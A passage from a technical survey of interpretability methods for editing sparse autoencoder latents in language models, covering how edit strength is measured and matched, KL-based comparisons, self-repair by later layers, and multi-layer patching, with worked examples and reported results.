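The filtered rankings also gave better latents for editing behaviour. Delisle and Tan chose five latents from the top 50 in each ranking and copied in their activations from another sentence to switch the model's preferred verb between "is" and "are". With the original rankings, the edit never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen2.5 7B. After filtering, it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively. In Gemma 2 2B, where tiles had not dominated the ranking, it worked about 65% of the time with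 or without filtering.

These success rates are still low in three of the four models, and neither remedy makes the whole dictionary reproducible. Under bypass, 44–68% of all latents had a match in another run, about the same as before. Filtering only changes which latents a researcher selects. Those latents may still be active at massive tokens, so researchers need a separate rule for editing those positions.

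### What "all tokens" can hide

In *Steering Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Teng and Balaganesh (2025) build a steering vector from the latents that differ most between two sets of texts. They first discard any latents that are most active on the BOS token, because these contributed little to the intended effect and often introduced artefacts into the output. But they add the finished vector at every token position, including the BOS token at the start of each prompt.

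Text length could explain why BOS latents appear in such a comparison even though the BOS vector is the same in both sets. Soo and colleagues average each latent over all tokens, so a latent with activation 400 at BOS and 0 elsewhere averages 40 over a ten-token text and 20 over a twenty-token one. If one set has shorter texts, this latent will look strongly associated with that set's concept.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) also adds a decoder direction to "every token", and its formula starts at the first position. For plain addition, this may do little harm. Suppose the made-up prompt gains a BOS token with a vector of length 1,000, and the encoder, never trained on such inputs, gives the latent an activation of 400 there. The same "all tokens" description then covers very different edits:

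| Operation | Edit at BOS | Edit where z = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 8d | 8d | 8d |
| Clamp to 8 | −392d | 8d |
| Zero ablation | −400d | none |
| Clamp to −20 if active | −420d | none |
| Multiply by 5 | 1,600d | none |

Adding 8d moves the BOS vector by less than 1% of its length, and the change stays small because the next layer rescales its input. The other edits move the vector by at least 39% of its length, and could weaken the attention sink if d overlaps with the direction of the massive activation. Editing only where the latent is active would still change BOS, because the latent counts as active there.

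A comparison of clamping with addition at "all tokens" may therefore include damage to the attention sink in only one condition. Repeating both conditions without editing the BOS token would show whether that damage explains the difference. In a model like Qwen2.5 7B, the repeat would also have to skip the other tokens with massive activations.

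## In what units is strength set, and how can two edits be compared fairly?

"Clamp to 10" can describe an edit much shorter than the activation it changes or one many times longer, depending on the unit. Papers measure strength in raw latent activation, in multiples of the latent's highest recorded activation, or as a fraction of the length of h. In the ten-token prompt, h has length 15 and the latent's maximum is 3. A strength of 2 then gives these edits at a token where the latent is inactive:

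| Unit of strength | Edit | Length compared with h |
|---|---|---|
| Raw latent activation | 2d | 13% |
| Multiples of the latent's maximum | 6d | 40% |
| Multiples of the length of h | 30d | 200% |

Louapre's best setting for the Eiffel Tower latent was 8.5, in units of raw activation. Someone who read it as a multiple of the maximum activation would make the edit almost five times too strong.

In their unlearning charts, Farrell and colleagues label settings "1x", "10x", "50x" and "100x", which readers could mistake for multiples of the maximum. The labels give raw values with the minus sign dropped, so "100x" means clamping to −100.

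### The length of the decoder direction

Even raw activation has no natural unit. The reconstruction depends only on the product of the latent's activation z and its decoder direction d. Doubling the length of d and halving z, by halving the encoder's weights, offset and threshold for that latent, leaves the contribution zd unchanged. These three versions of the made-up latent are therefore equivalent until someone clamps them:

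| Length of d | Activation at token 4 | Contribution at token 4 | Distance h moves when clamped to 10 from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 40 |

Zero ablation, multiplication and clamping to a multiple of the maximum give the same edit in all three versions, because the latent's values shrink as its direction grows. The convention matters only for operations that use an absolute number, such as clamping to 10 or adding 10d.

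Most SAE developers avoid the problem by giving every decoder direction length one. The *Gemma Scope* team rescales the directions after every training step. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes normalising them further after training and adjusting the encoder to match, so that the SAE's output stays the same.

Templeton and colleagues let the lengths of the decoder directions vary. They define a latent's activation as the encoder's output multiplied by the length of the latent's decoder direction, which is the value the latent would have if that direction had length one. Their sparsity penalty uses the same product. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the encoder's outputs and lengthening the directions. Code that clamps the encoder's output directly would need to divide the target activation by the direction's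 length.

### The scale of the SAE's input

The lengths of raw activations can differ by orders of magnitude between parts of a model, so some developers multiply activations by a constant before encoding them, which lets the same training settings work everywhere. They don't all choose the same scale. *Gemma Scope* sets the average squared length to 1, whereas Templeton and colleagues set it to the number of dimensions.

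In a model with 4,096 dimensions, these two conventions differ by a factor of 64 in length. Suppose raw activations have a typical length of 15 and d has length one on the SAE's own scale. Clamping an inactive latent to 10 then has these effects:

| SAE's input scale | Typical length on that scale | Distance the model's own h moves |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 15 | 10 |
| Average squared length 1 | 1 | 150 |
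| Average squared length 4,096 | 64 | 2.3 |

The *Gemma Scope* team folded its scaling constant into the weights before release, so those SAEs accept raw activations. Llama Scope's downloadable files need a conversion first. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follows the developers' procedure, which folds in the input scaling, sets the decoder directions to length one and adjusts the encoder to compensate. Skipping these steps can produce edits of the wrong size without causing an error message.

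Removing the constant doesn't make raw values comparable between layers. If the activation h is ten times longer at a late layer than at an early one, an added vector of 10d is a tenth as large relative to h at the late layer.

The scale can also vary from token to token. *ScopeSAE* (2026) subtracts the mean of each activation's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and reverses both steps after decoding. Clamping a latent from 0 to 10 therefore moves h by 10 times the standard deviation of that token's activation. With 4,096 coordinates averaging about zero, h moves by 2.3 for an activation of length 15 and by 156 for a first-token activation of length 1,000.

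### Highest activation on which texts?

Measuring strength in multiples of the latent's maximum avoids both scaling problems, but the maximum depends on the texts used to find it. Farrell and colleagues' evolution latent peaked at 2.6 on web text and 10.88 on the same number of tokens from biology questions, so "five times the maximum" could mean 13 or 54. The clamp to −20 that changed the model's answer about bats was −7.7 times the web maximum and −1.8 times the biology maximum.

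The maximum also depends on the amount of text, since adding text can raise it but never lower it. A single unusual token can set it. If that token is the first in its sequence, where many SAEs give unreliable activations, the unit may have little to do with the latent's concept. A high percentile over ordinary tokens would be more stable, though for a rare latent it should be taken only over tokens where the latent is active.

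In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how much the source of the maximum matters for steering. For their main results, they steered by addition and took the maxima from Neuronpedia. In a second run, they computed each maximum on the texts AxBench uses to test concept detection, as they did for the other steering methods.

| Model and layer | Neuronpedia maximum | Maximum on AxBench texts |
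|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.177 | 0.166 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.151 | 0.150 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.191 | 0.163 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 0.140 | 0.128 |
| Average | 0.165 | 0.152 |

The overall score fell slightly in all four settings, but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

This doesn't show that the two maxima are interchangeable at a fixed factor, because Wu and colleagues tried 14 multiples of the maximum for each concept, chose the best one on five instructions, and scored it on five others. If a new maximum is half the old one, a factor of 4 gives the same edit that a factor of 2 gave before. The 14 factors they list for clamping run from 0.4 to 100, and none is more than twice the one before it, so a grid like this can compensate for most changes of unit. It can't compensate when a latent never activates on the chosen texts, because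 the maximum is then zero and so is the edit at every factor.

### Fractions of the activation's length

A fraction of the length of h is the easiest unit to compare across layers and models, and it also works for steering vectors that don't come from an SAE. But it requires choosing which length to use, because h can be far longer at a few tokens than at the rest.

Suppose one token in 100 has length 1,000 and the others have length 15. The median length is 15, the mean is about 25, and the root mean square, the square root of the average squared length, is about 101. "Half the typical length" could mean 7.5, 12 or 51. Half of each token's own length is 7.5 at ordinary tokens and 500 at the long one. The median over ordinary tokens is the safest choice for a constant edit.

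Readers can convert between these units if a paper gives the length of the edit in the model's activation space, the median length of h at that layer, and the latent's maximum activation and the texts it was measured on.

### Equal length does not mean equal effect

Two edits of the same length can change the output by very different amounts, because later layers react strongly to movement along some directions and barely at all along others. One way to measure the change in output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(v) is the original probability of token v and q(v) is its probability after the edit, then

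KL = sum over all tokens v of p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v)).

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. If an edit raises the probability of "Turkish" from 0.5 to 0.8 and leaves the proportions among all other tokens unchanged, the KL is 0.22 nats. Lowering the probability to 0.2 instead also gives 0.22 nats, so KL shows how much the output changed but not whether "Turkish" became more or less likely.

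Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, use KL to give different steering directions comparable strengths. They add each direction while the model continues neutral prompts, which have nothing to do with the behaviour under study. They then adjust its coefficient c until the average KL over 16 tokens is between 0.09 and 0.11 nats. For a small edit along a unit direction v,

KL ≈ ½ × c² × s(v),

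where s(v) is the sensitivity of the output to movement along v. (In matrix form it is vᵀFv, where F is the Fisher information matrix.) If s(v) is 0.02 for one direction and 0.0002 for another, a KL of 0.1 takes an edit of length 3.2 along the first but 32 along the second. At equal length, the KL would differ by a factor of 100.

The same approximation predicts the change in a behaviour score:

change in score ≈ √(2 × KL) × (slope of the score along v) / √s(v).

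When two edits have equal KL, the remaining differences between them come from how well each direction targets the behaviour relative to its general effect on the output.

Luo and colleagues tested a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, built from average differences between activations. It moved their score by 4.23, while 95% of 320 random directions at the same KL moved it by less than 2.35. That threshold rose to 3.84 when they drew the random directions from the eight dimensions along which activations vary most. Equal KL makes the comparison fairer, but how specific the vector appears still depends on the choice of control directions.

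### The same latents with different values

Zhang and colleagues applied both kinds of matching to SAE latents. They held the model, dictionary, chosen latents and prompts fixed and changed only how they computed the latents' values.

Those values depend on the dictionary and on the method used to calculate them. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that an SAE's encoder calculates them in a single pass, while traditional sparse coding solves an optimisation problem for each input. The encoder is faster but less precise. Zhang and colleagues compared the encoder's values with those from a refit, which keeps the same active latents and finds the non-negative values that reconstruct h best. The refit's reconstruction error is therefore no larger than the encoder's.

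Their main task was choosing between "is" and "are":

1. Take two prompts that differ in the number of the subject, such as "The schoolgirl near the iceberg" and "The schoolgirls near the iceberg".
2. At each token, subtract the chosen latents' values in the singular prompt from their values in the plural prompt, and decode the difference into a vector.
3. Add these vectors to the singular prompt's activations, leaving out the BOS token and the last token. The other latents and the error term stay in place.
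4. Measure how far the preference moves from "is" towards "are", in logits.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the procedure in the opposite direction. The effect gap is the absolute difference between the shift from the encoder's values and the shift from the refitted values. They also counted an answer change whenever the edit made the other prompt's verb the preferred one.

They then rescaled the refitted edit to match the encoder's edit in one of several ways. Matching total length multiplies the whole edit by one factor. Matching length at each position uses a separate factor for each token. If the encoder's edit has lengths 3 and 4 at two tokens and the refitted edit has lengths 4 and 3, both have a total length of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so of these two methods only the second changes the refitted edit. For KL matching, they searched on each prompt for one factor between 0 and 2 that gave the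 refitted edit the same KL as the encoder's edit.

The main test used 304 new inputs for Llama 3.1 8B and a group of 12 latents. Zhang and colleagues fixed the sentences and the main analysis before measuring any effects. The encoder's values changed the answer on 175 inputs. "Lost" counts how many of these changes the refitted values did not produce, and "gained" counts the changes they produced on other inputs.

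| Quantity matched | Mean effect gap (logits) | Answer changes lost | Answer changes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.213 | 3 | 9 |
| Total length | 0.181 | 11 | 1 |
| Length at each position | 0.134 | 10 | 2 |
| KL over all tokens | 0.021 | 0 | 0 |
| KL without "is" and "are" | 0.029 | 2 | 0 |

Matching KL left a gap 0.160 logits smaller than matching total length did (95% interval 0.131 to 0.191). It also left a smaller gap in all five earlier sets of inputs, which covered three models and two tasks.

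There were 12 disagreements about the answer without length matching, and still 12 after matching either total length or length at each position. Before matching, most were extra answer changes, which suggests that the refitted edit was slightly too strong. After matching, most were missing changes, so the edit had probably become slightly too weak.

These disagreements occur where the two verbs are almost tied after the edit. In one example, which Zhang and colleagues picked afterwards as an illustration, "is" led by 4.923 logits before the edit, and the encoder's edit put "are" ahead by 0.233. The refitted edit left "is" ahead by 0.034 when matched on total length, but put "are" ahead by 0.211 when matched on KL. All the gaps in the table are small compared with the edit's effect, which had a median of 3.33 logits on an earlier set of inputs for the same latents.

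### Why KL matching has an advantage

Matching edits by KL partly matches them on the effect being compared. If "is" and "are" were the only possible next tokens, the original probabilities and the KL would determine the new preference between them, except for the direction of the change. Two edits with equal KL that shifted the preference in the same direction would then have identical effects. Real models spread probability over more tokens, but the two verbs still contribute to the KL.

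Zhang and colleagues addressed this by removing both verbs from the distribution, rescaling the remaining probabilities and matching the KL computed on them. The gap rose only from 0.021 to 0.029. But they warn that the rest of the vocabulary may still carry information about the answer, since "was" and "were", for example, also depend on whether the subject is singular or plural.

The ranking was different on a second task, in which Gemma 2 2B had to choose between "himself" and "herself" after prompts that described a person as male or female. Only 24 inputs could be matched in all three main ways. On those inputs, the mean gap was 0.012 logits when matching by length at each position, 0.047 by KL over all tokens and 0.085 by total length.

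This result is less surprising given that, on these inputs, the refitted edit pointed in almost the same direction as the encoder's (average cosine about 0.998) but distributed its length differently over the tokens. Correcting the length at each position therefore nearly reproduced the encoder's edit. A single factor for the whole edit can't do that, whether it is chosen to match length or KL. The ranking is tentative because it is based on only 24 inputs and has no confidence interval.

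Leaving out the answer tokens made matters worse on the gender task. On 40 inputs, it raised the mean gap from 0.089 logits without any matching to 0.139, although the KL of the remaining tokens matched every time. The full KL splits into three parts:

KL = K₁ + P × K₂ + (1 − P) × K₃

Here P is the original total probability of the two answers, and K₁ measures the change in that total. K₂ measures the change in the balance between the two answers, and K₃ measures the change among all other tokens. Matching the edits with the answers left out matches only K₃. On the gender task, this brought the K₃ term closer to its value under the encoder's edit, but it moved the K₂ term, which reflects the choice between "himself" and "herself", further from its value under that edit.

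### How far does matching go?

Zhang and colleagues also built a harder test of matching by length. They searched for latent values that reconstruct h as well as the encoder's and give an edit of the same length at every token, but in as different a direction as they could find. In Gemma 2 9B, the two edits had a median cosine of 0.83, and their effects differed by 0.752 logits on average. KL matching reduced this difference to 0.028 and the number of disagreements about the answer from 77 to 8.

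Those figures cover 478 of 504 inputs. On the other 26, no factor up to 2 gave the right KL, and these were the hardest cases, with an average original gap of 1.975 logits. When every input is included at its best attempted factor, the mean gap after matching was 0.076. Reporting only the successful matches makes the two edits look more alike than they are.

Most of the improvement also required a separate factor for every input. Zhang and colleagues used other sentences to choose one shared factor, 1.25, which reduced the mean gap only from 0.876 to 0.704 logits. Individual factors reduced it to 0.046 on the same inputs. The shared factor increased the gap on 216 of the 346 inputs. Anyone steering a model on new prompts has to set the strength in advance, so the shared factor's results are more realistic.

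Edits to different latents can have the same KL but different effects. In a small test on the same model, Zhang and colleagues weakened the edit to the agreement latents until its KL matched that of an edit to six random latents, about 0.001 nats. On the 25 of 34 inputs where they achieved this match, editing the agreement latents shifted the preference between the verbs by 0.730 logits, compared with 0.098 for the random latents. The edits were too weak to change any answers, but the difference is good evidence that the agreement latents affected the verb more specifically.

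In these tests, a small gap means only that an edit acts like the encoder's. Zhang and colleagues warn that this agreement does not measure correctness. The refitted values reconstruct the activation at least as well as the encoder's values do, so the encoder may be the less accurate of the two when they disagree. Both may also misrepresent how the model chooses its verb, even if they agree.

### What has to be held equal?

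A fair comparison of clamping with addition, or of one latent with another, needs the same prompts, token positions, treatment of the error term and text-generation settings for both edits. The strengths must also be comparable, and matching the edits' lengths may not be enough. In the ten-token prompt, adding 1.92d at every token has the same total length as clamping to 2, but at token 4 the addition strengthens the latent while the clamp weakens it.

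A more useful comparison for steering holds side effects equal. A researcher can set the strengths so that every edit causes the same KL divergence on unrelated text, then measure the target behaviour on new prompts. Luo and colleagues follow this order and never use behaviour scores to choose a strength. The method fails for a conditional edit that never triggers on the unrelated text, because its KL divergence there is zero at every strength. Such an edit needs reference text that sometimes triggers it.

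Another fair way to compare methods is to use each one at its own best strength, as AxBench does. Each method then needs a wide enough range of strengths, a similar number of settings, and separate prompts for choosing the strength and for scoring the result. The Eiffel Tower experiment doesn't meet this standard because it tested clamping only at a strength tuned for addition.

Ablations are different because their definition fixes their size. Making a zero ablation 1.5 times as long to match another edit would take the made-up latent from 3 to −1.5 instead of 0, so it would no longer be an ablation. It makes more sense to match the control to the ablation, for example by zeroing random latents whose contributions to h have similar lengths. If the question is whether the latent specifically affects one behaviour, the controls should also cause a similar KL on other text.

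## What happens when later layers recompute, or when several layers are edited?

After an edit at layer 15 of a 32-layer model, layers 16 to 32 run on the changed activation. Their new outputs can strengthen the edit's effect, weaken it or cancel it. The change in the model's answer therefore includes the effects of these new outputs.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an edit's total effect from its direct effect, using terms from the study of causality. The total effect is the change in the output when later layers recompute in response to the edit. The direct effect is the change when everything those layers write is held at its original value, so that the edit reaches the output only directly.

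The direct effect is easy to compute because the residual stream is a running sum, so the edit reaches the end unchanged. The model then divides the final vector by a scale σ and takes its dot product with a vector w for each token, which gives that token's logit. If σ also stays at its original value,

direct effect on the logit = (edit · w) / σ.

Suppose a latent has activation 3 at token 10, the last token of the made-up prompt, so zeroing it makes the edit −3d. If d·w is 4 and σ is 10, the direct effect is −3 × 4 / 10 = −1.2 logits. If the logit falls by only 0.5, the later layers and the final rescaling have offset the other 0.7.

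The latent for Turkish place names has no direct effect on the answer, because it is active at token 4 and the model predicts the answer from token 10. Only attention in later layers can carry a change from token 4 to token 10. A direct effect of zero is therefore weak evidence that a latent in the middle of a prompt doesn't influence the answer.

Researchers can also hold only some things fixed:

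| Held at its original value | What the measured effect includes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | All reactions of later layers (total effect) |
| Attention patterns | Changes in what tokens pass on, but not in where they attend |
| One latent at a later layer | All routes except those through that latent |
| All later attention and MLP outputs, and σ | The straight path only (direct effect) |

### Do later layers make up for an ablation?

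McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, then ablated the layer by swapping in its output from other prompts and measured how far that logit fell. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the direct contribution. One would expect it to fall by at least that much, since later layers also lose an input.

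In earlier examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more, and late MLP layers lowered the top answer's logit less than they had before the ablation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the tests to single attention heads and ordinary text. It found this compensation, called self-repair, in many later layers of several models, but the repair was incomplete and noisy.

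Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components can appear to compensate for an ablation ("self-repair") without any backup component switching on. Suppose an early component adds 3 to a logit, and a later one always subtracts 0.4 times whatever the early one adds, so together they contribute 3 − 1.2 = 1.8. Ablating the early component removes its 3, but the later one then stops subtracting 1.2, so the logit falls by only 1.8. The later component seems to have repaired 40% of the damage, although it follows the same rule with and without the ablation.

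Ahmad and colleagues looked for this pattern in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. They changed these neurons in steps from their values on one statement to those on its opposite, and measured what later components contributed at each step. If a component switches on after damage, its contribution should jump.

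Of the 81 later components that the neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable straight-line response, with 52 opposing the neurons' signal and 16 reinforcing it. Lines fitted to three steps predicted the steps in between fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

This is good evidence for standing opposition in one task, but it doesn't show that every earlier case of self-repair has the same cause, partly because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose outputs were related to words for truth and falsity. Where their explanation holds, though, the total effect isn't an underestimate. In the example, 1.8 measures how much the output depends on the early component, and 3 measures how much that component itself writes.

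The lines also held only while the neurons stayed between their two natural values. Ahmad and colleagues measure an edit's position relative to that range with a number λ. For a latent with activation a on a prompt and a′ on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, setting it to v gives

λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′).

The value is 1 when the latent is unchanged and −1 when a is fully swapped for a′. If a = 3 and a′ = 0, zeroing the latent is a full swap. If a = 3 and a′ = 2, zeroing it gives −5, far outside the natural range.

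A component's importance also depends on which other components are still working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this to find backups by ablating the main circuit, then checking which previously weak components have become important.

### Evidence from SAE latents

None of those experiments used SAE latents. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence, though it mostly shows redundancy, which can look like compensation.

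In an experiment on Gemma 2 2B, researchers took each latent active at the end of a layer as a target and looked for its likely sources in the layer's incoming residual stream, attention output and MLP output. In each of these three places, they chose the latent whose decoder direction was most similar to the target's. They then removed active sources at one token and checked whether the target stayed active.

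When a latent had several active sources, removing one often left it active. Deactivating it usually required removing all of them, and even that didn't always work, probably because the matching had missed some sources.

A second source compensates for an edit only if the edit changes its output, so a source that was already supplying the concept and keeps doing so hasn't compensated. Laptev and colleagues sometimes saw a new source become active after they removed one. But some of these new sources were in the attention output, which the model computes before the MLP output they had edited, so the edit couldn't have caused them. They attribute these cases to sporadic behaviour and mention self-repair only as a hypothesis.

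*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) found later latents that behave approximately like the OR or AND of earlier ones. If a later latent is active whenever either of two earlier ones is, zeroing one of them may do nothing, but zeroing both turns it off, so adding up the effects of the single ablations underestimates their joint effect. If the later latent needs both, zeroing either one turns it off and zeroing the other as well adds nothing, so the sum overestimates the joint effect.

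Testing properly for compensation would mean lowering a latent in steps and recording how the contributions of latents in later layers change, as Ahmad and colleagues did for neurons.

### One concept with a latent at two layers

Editing several layers creates a further problem, because the first edit changes what the second SAE encodes.

Suppose the made-up model has one latent for Turkish place names at layer 10 and another at layer 15, both with decoder direction d. At token 4, the first has activation 3. The residual stream carries this contribution forward unchanged, and layers 11 to 15 add 1 more along d, so the second latent has activation 4.

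The second edit is (new value − old value) × d, where the old value can be either the 4 recorded in the original run or the value the layer-15 encoder returns in the edited run, after the first edit has reached that layer. The last two columns give the final amount along d for each choice, with the error term kept.

| Instruction | First edit | Second latent on arrival | Final amount, recomputed value | Final amount, recorded value |
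|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set both to 0 | −3d | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Set both to 8 | 5d | 9 | 8 | 13 |
| Multiply both by 2 | 3d | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| Set the first to 0 and the second to 4 | −3d | 1 | 4 | 1 |

With the recorded value, zeroing both latents removes the same 3 twice and leaves −3. With the recomputed value, the second clamp to 8 subtracts d, which undoes part of the first edit. In the last row, a recomputed clamp cancels all of the first edit along d. This cancellation would ruin a steering experiment, but it is what a researcher wants when holding a later latent fixed to measure the first edit's effect through other routes.

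Recomputed values are therefore the natural choice for clamping and ablation, because they make each latent's contribution match its stated value. With recorded values, a "zero ablation" may leave a nonzero contribution. Plain addition doesn't require this choice because it doesn't use the latent's activation, but it can still duplicate an effect. Adding 5d at both layers leaves 14, since both additions reach the later layers.

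Restoring the error term from the wrong run is a bigger mistake. Suppose a program takes the reconstruction and the error at layer 15 from the original run, changes one latent and writes the result back. This restores the original activation plus one edit, which erases the layer-10 edit's effect on that token's residual stream. The reconstruction and the error therefore both have to come from the current run.

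In a real model, the layers between two edits may amplify or rotate the first one. Even at the same layer, running the encoder again after a clamp won't necessarily return the value that was set. This kind of overlap may be one reason eight Eiffel Tower latents steered barely better than one.

Editing several layers can still help. Laptev and colleagues tried to keep Gemma 2 2B from writing about scientific concepts after a prompt about theoretical physics. They got a better balance of topic removal and coherence when they suppressed related latents at all layers up to a given one than when they suppressed them at that layer alone. When they promoted a topic instead, editing several layers usually strengthened it but could make the text worse.

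For promotion, they reduced the strength with depth, by about 5% per layer in one scheme. Even with that reduction, edits at ten consecutive layers add up to about eight times the first edit if the residual stream carries every addition forward.

### Constrained and iterative patching

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had to deal with the same double counting when they traced circuits through several layers in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Instead of SAEs, which reconstruct an activation from itself, they used transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input. In their cross-layer version, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

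A latent that writes to several layers has a decoder direction for each one, and adding all of them during a normal run can exaggerate the latent's effect. If the MLP output at layer 2 affects the output at layer 3, an edit at layer 2 already changes layer 3, and the edit at layer 3 then adds the change again.

Their main solution, constrained patching, works as follows:

1. Run the original model and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
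2. Choose a range of layers, change the latent's activation, and add the resulting change to each recorded MLP output in the range.
3. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these values, so that they cannot react to the edit.
4. Let the MLP layers after the range recompute, with attention patterns still fixed.

The choice of layer range affects the result. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". Latents for "Analytics" influence this answer mostly through latents at layer 13 and beyond that promote parts of the acronym. If the range includes those layers, it holds the later latents' outputs fixed, so suppressing the "Analytics" latents has less effect.

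Iterative patching instead recomputes the latents layer by layer within the range. This captures knock-on effects, but errors can build up through repeated encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a predicted link between two latents. They point out that a direct link is almost guaranteed to pass this test when attention patterns are fixed, so the informative results are the effects further along the chain.

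They checked their predictions by ablating every latent in the circuits for 20 prompts, with a range of three layers. The predicted influence of one latent on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They note that such predictions could fail if previously inactive components correct for the ablation, but a correlation below 1 doesn't show that this happened. They often had to set latents to negative multiples of their original values to change the output, which they attribute to having captured only part of the mechanism.

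Most of these rules carry over to SAEs, with some changes. Fixing the attention patterns works the same way because it involves only the language model. It also hides any effect a latent has through changes in where tokens attend.

Replacing an MLP output with a precomputed value leaves the other contributions to the residual stream in place. A residual-stream SAE reconstructs the whole sum, so writing a precomputed sum at layer 15 would erase an edit made at layer 10. The SAE counterpart of constrained patching is to edit layer 10 and hold the attention patterns and the MLP outputs of layers 11 to 15 at their original values. Any change in the layer-15 latent then does not depend on recomputed MLP outputs.

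In the two-layer example, iterative patching uses the recomputed values. If the researcher restores the error term each time, repeated encoding adds no reconstruction error to the activation.

Transcoder latents replace the MLP's nonlinear step, so with everything else frozen, an earlier latent's direct contribution to a later one's input is its activation times a fixed number. This simple prediction doesn't work for SAE latents at different layers, because the model's own nonlinear MLPs still run between them.

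### Encoding only what is new at each layer

The two Turkish latents overlap because each SAE encodes the full residual stream, including what earlier layers wrote. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) remove much of this overlap before encoding. They choose several layers and fit a linear map A with an offset c that predicts each chosen layer's activation from the activation at the previous chosen layer. They train the later layer's SAE only on the difference between the actual and predicted activations.

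In an edited run, the method goes through the chosen layers in order:

1. Take the previous chosen layer's reconstruction ĥ, including any edit, and compute the prediction Aĥ + c.
2. Subtract this prediction from the activation that has actually arrived.
3. Encode and decode the remainder, after rescaling it.
4. Add the prediction back and write the result into the model.

In the two-layer example, the map would carry the 3 forward, and the second latent would encode only the 1 that layers 11 to 15 added. Zeroing the first latent lowers both the prediction and the arriving activation by 3, so the second latent's recomputed value is still 1, the same as its recorded value. Zeroing both latents therefore removes the concept exactly once. The drawback is that zeroing the second latent alone now removes only 1 and leaves the 3 from layer 10.

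Poduval and colleagues compared ReSAE with ordinary SAEs using two kinds of test. In the first, they replaced activations at four to seven layers with reconstructions and left every latent unchanged. In the second, they zeroed latents linked to a concept, either the top n across all layers or the top n at each layer. The table shows results with 160 active latents per token at each layer.

| Test | Better result | Ordinary SAEs | ReSAE |
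|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, rise in loss on reconstructions | lower | 1.591–2.371 | 0.743–1.093 |
| Gemma 2 9B, targeting a concept, top n overall | higher | 0.121 | 0.118 |
| Gemma 2 9B, targeting a concept, top n per layer | higher | 0.220 | 0.252 |
| Pythia-1.4B, removing a misleading cue, top n overall | higher | 0.035 | −0.022 |
| Pythia-1.4B, removing a misleading cue, top n per layer | higher | −0.013 | −0.124 |

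ReSAE roughly halved the damage from reconstruction in Gemma, but the remaining rise of 0.743 in loss still about doubles the model's perplexity. Restoring the error term would remove this damage, so for edits that keep the term, ReSAE is worth using only if its latents are better to edit. In Pythia, ReSAE reconstructed less of the variance than ordinary SAEs did. It also did less damage than they did only with 160 or 320 active latents, while ordinary SAEs did less when few were active.

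Those losses come from a single run in which each SAE receives activations already changed by earlier replacements. Poduval and colleagues also tested feeding each SAE activations from the original run. With 320 active latents, ReSAE then brought Pythia's loss to 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model. But if the replacement covers every token, the last one overwrites all the earlier ones, so this test can't measure how errors build up across layers.

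They also compared the damage from replacing all layers together with the sum of the damage from replacing each layer alone. If four separate replacements each raised the loss by 0.5 and all four together raised it by 1.2, the difference would be 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.8. A negative difference means that the separate replacements partly repeat the same damage, so it is not harmful in itself. Ordinary SAEs had large negative differences in Pythia, while ReSAE's were closer to zero with 80 or more active latents, which makes its combined damage easier to predict.

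Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, steered at all layers at once without restoring the reconstruction error. They had trained each layer's latents to predict the next layer's latents. They measured each method against its own run at strength zero and compared methods at equal KL divergence added by steering. Their method did best in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task.

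In ablation tests, ReSAE was better at targeting a concept when the edit covered every layer, but worse at removing a misleading cue without harming the useful signal. Editing more layers didn't help ordinary SAEs with the second task either. At all four sparsity levels, zeroing the top n latents at each of Pythia's four layers scored lower than zeroing n in total. Zeroing n at each layer removes four times as many latents, so the lower scores may come from the number of latents removed rather than from how the edits interact.

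## How can one check that an edit did what was intended?

Most mistakes in an SAE intervention leave the program running normally. The model still writes fluent text, and the researcher sees only that the latent seems to have a large effect, or none. A few inexpensive checks reveal most of these mistakes, and it makes sense to run them in this order:

| Check | Expected result | Faults it can reveal |
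|---|---|---|
| Set the latent to its own value | Same output, apart from rounding | Error term missing or taken from another run |
| Compare the SAE's reconstruction with its published quality | Similar figures | Wrong layer, wrong scale, wrong version of the model |
| Record h′ − h at every token | The intended vector at the intended tokens | Edit skipped, repeated or misplaced |
| Divide the length of h′ − h by the length of h | Depends on the purpose | Edit too weak to matter, or strong enough to break the model |
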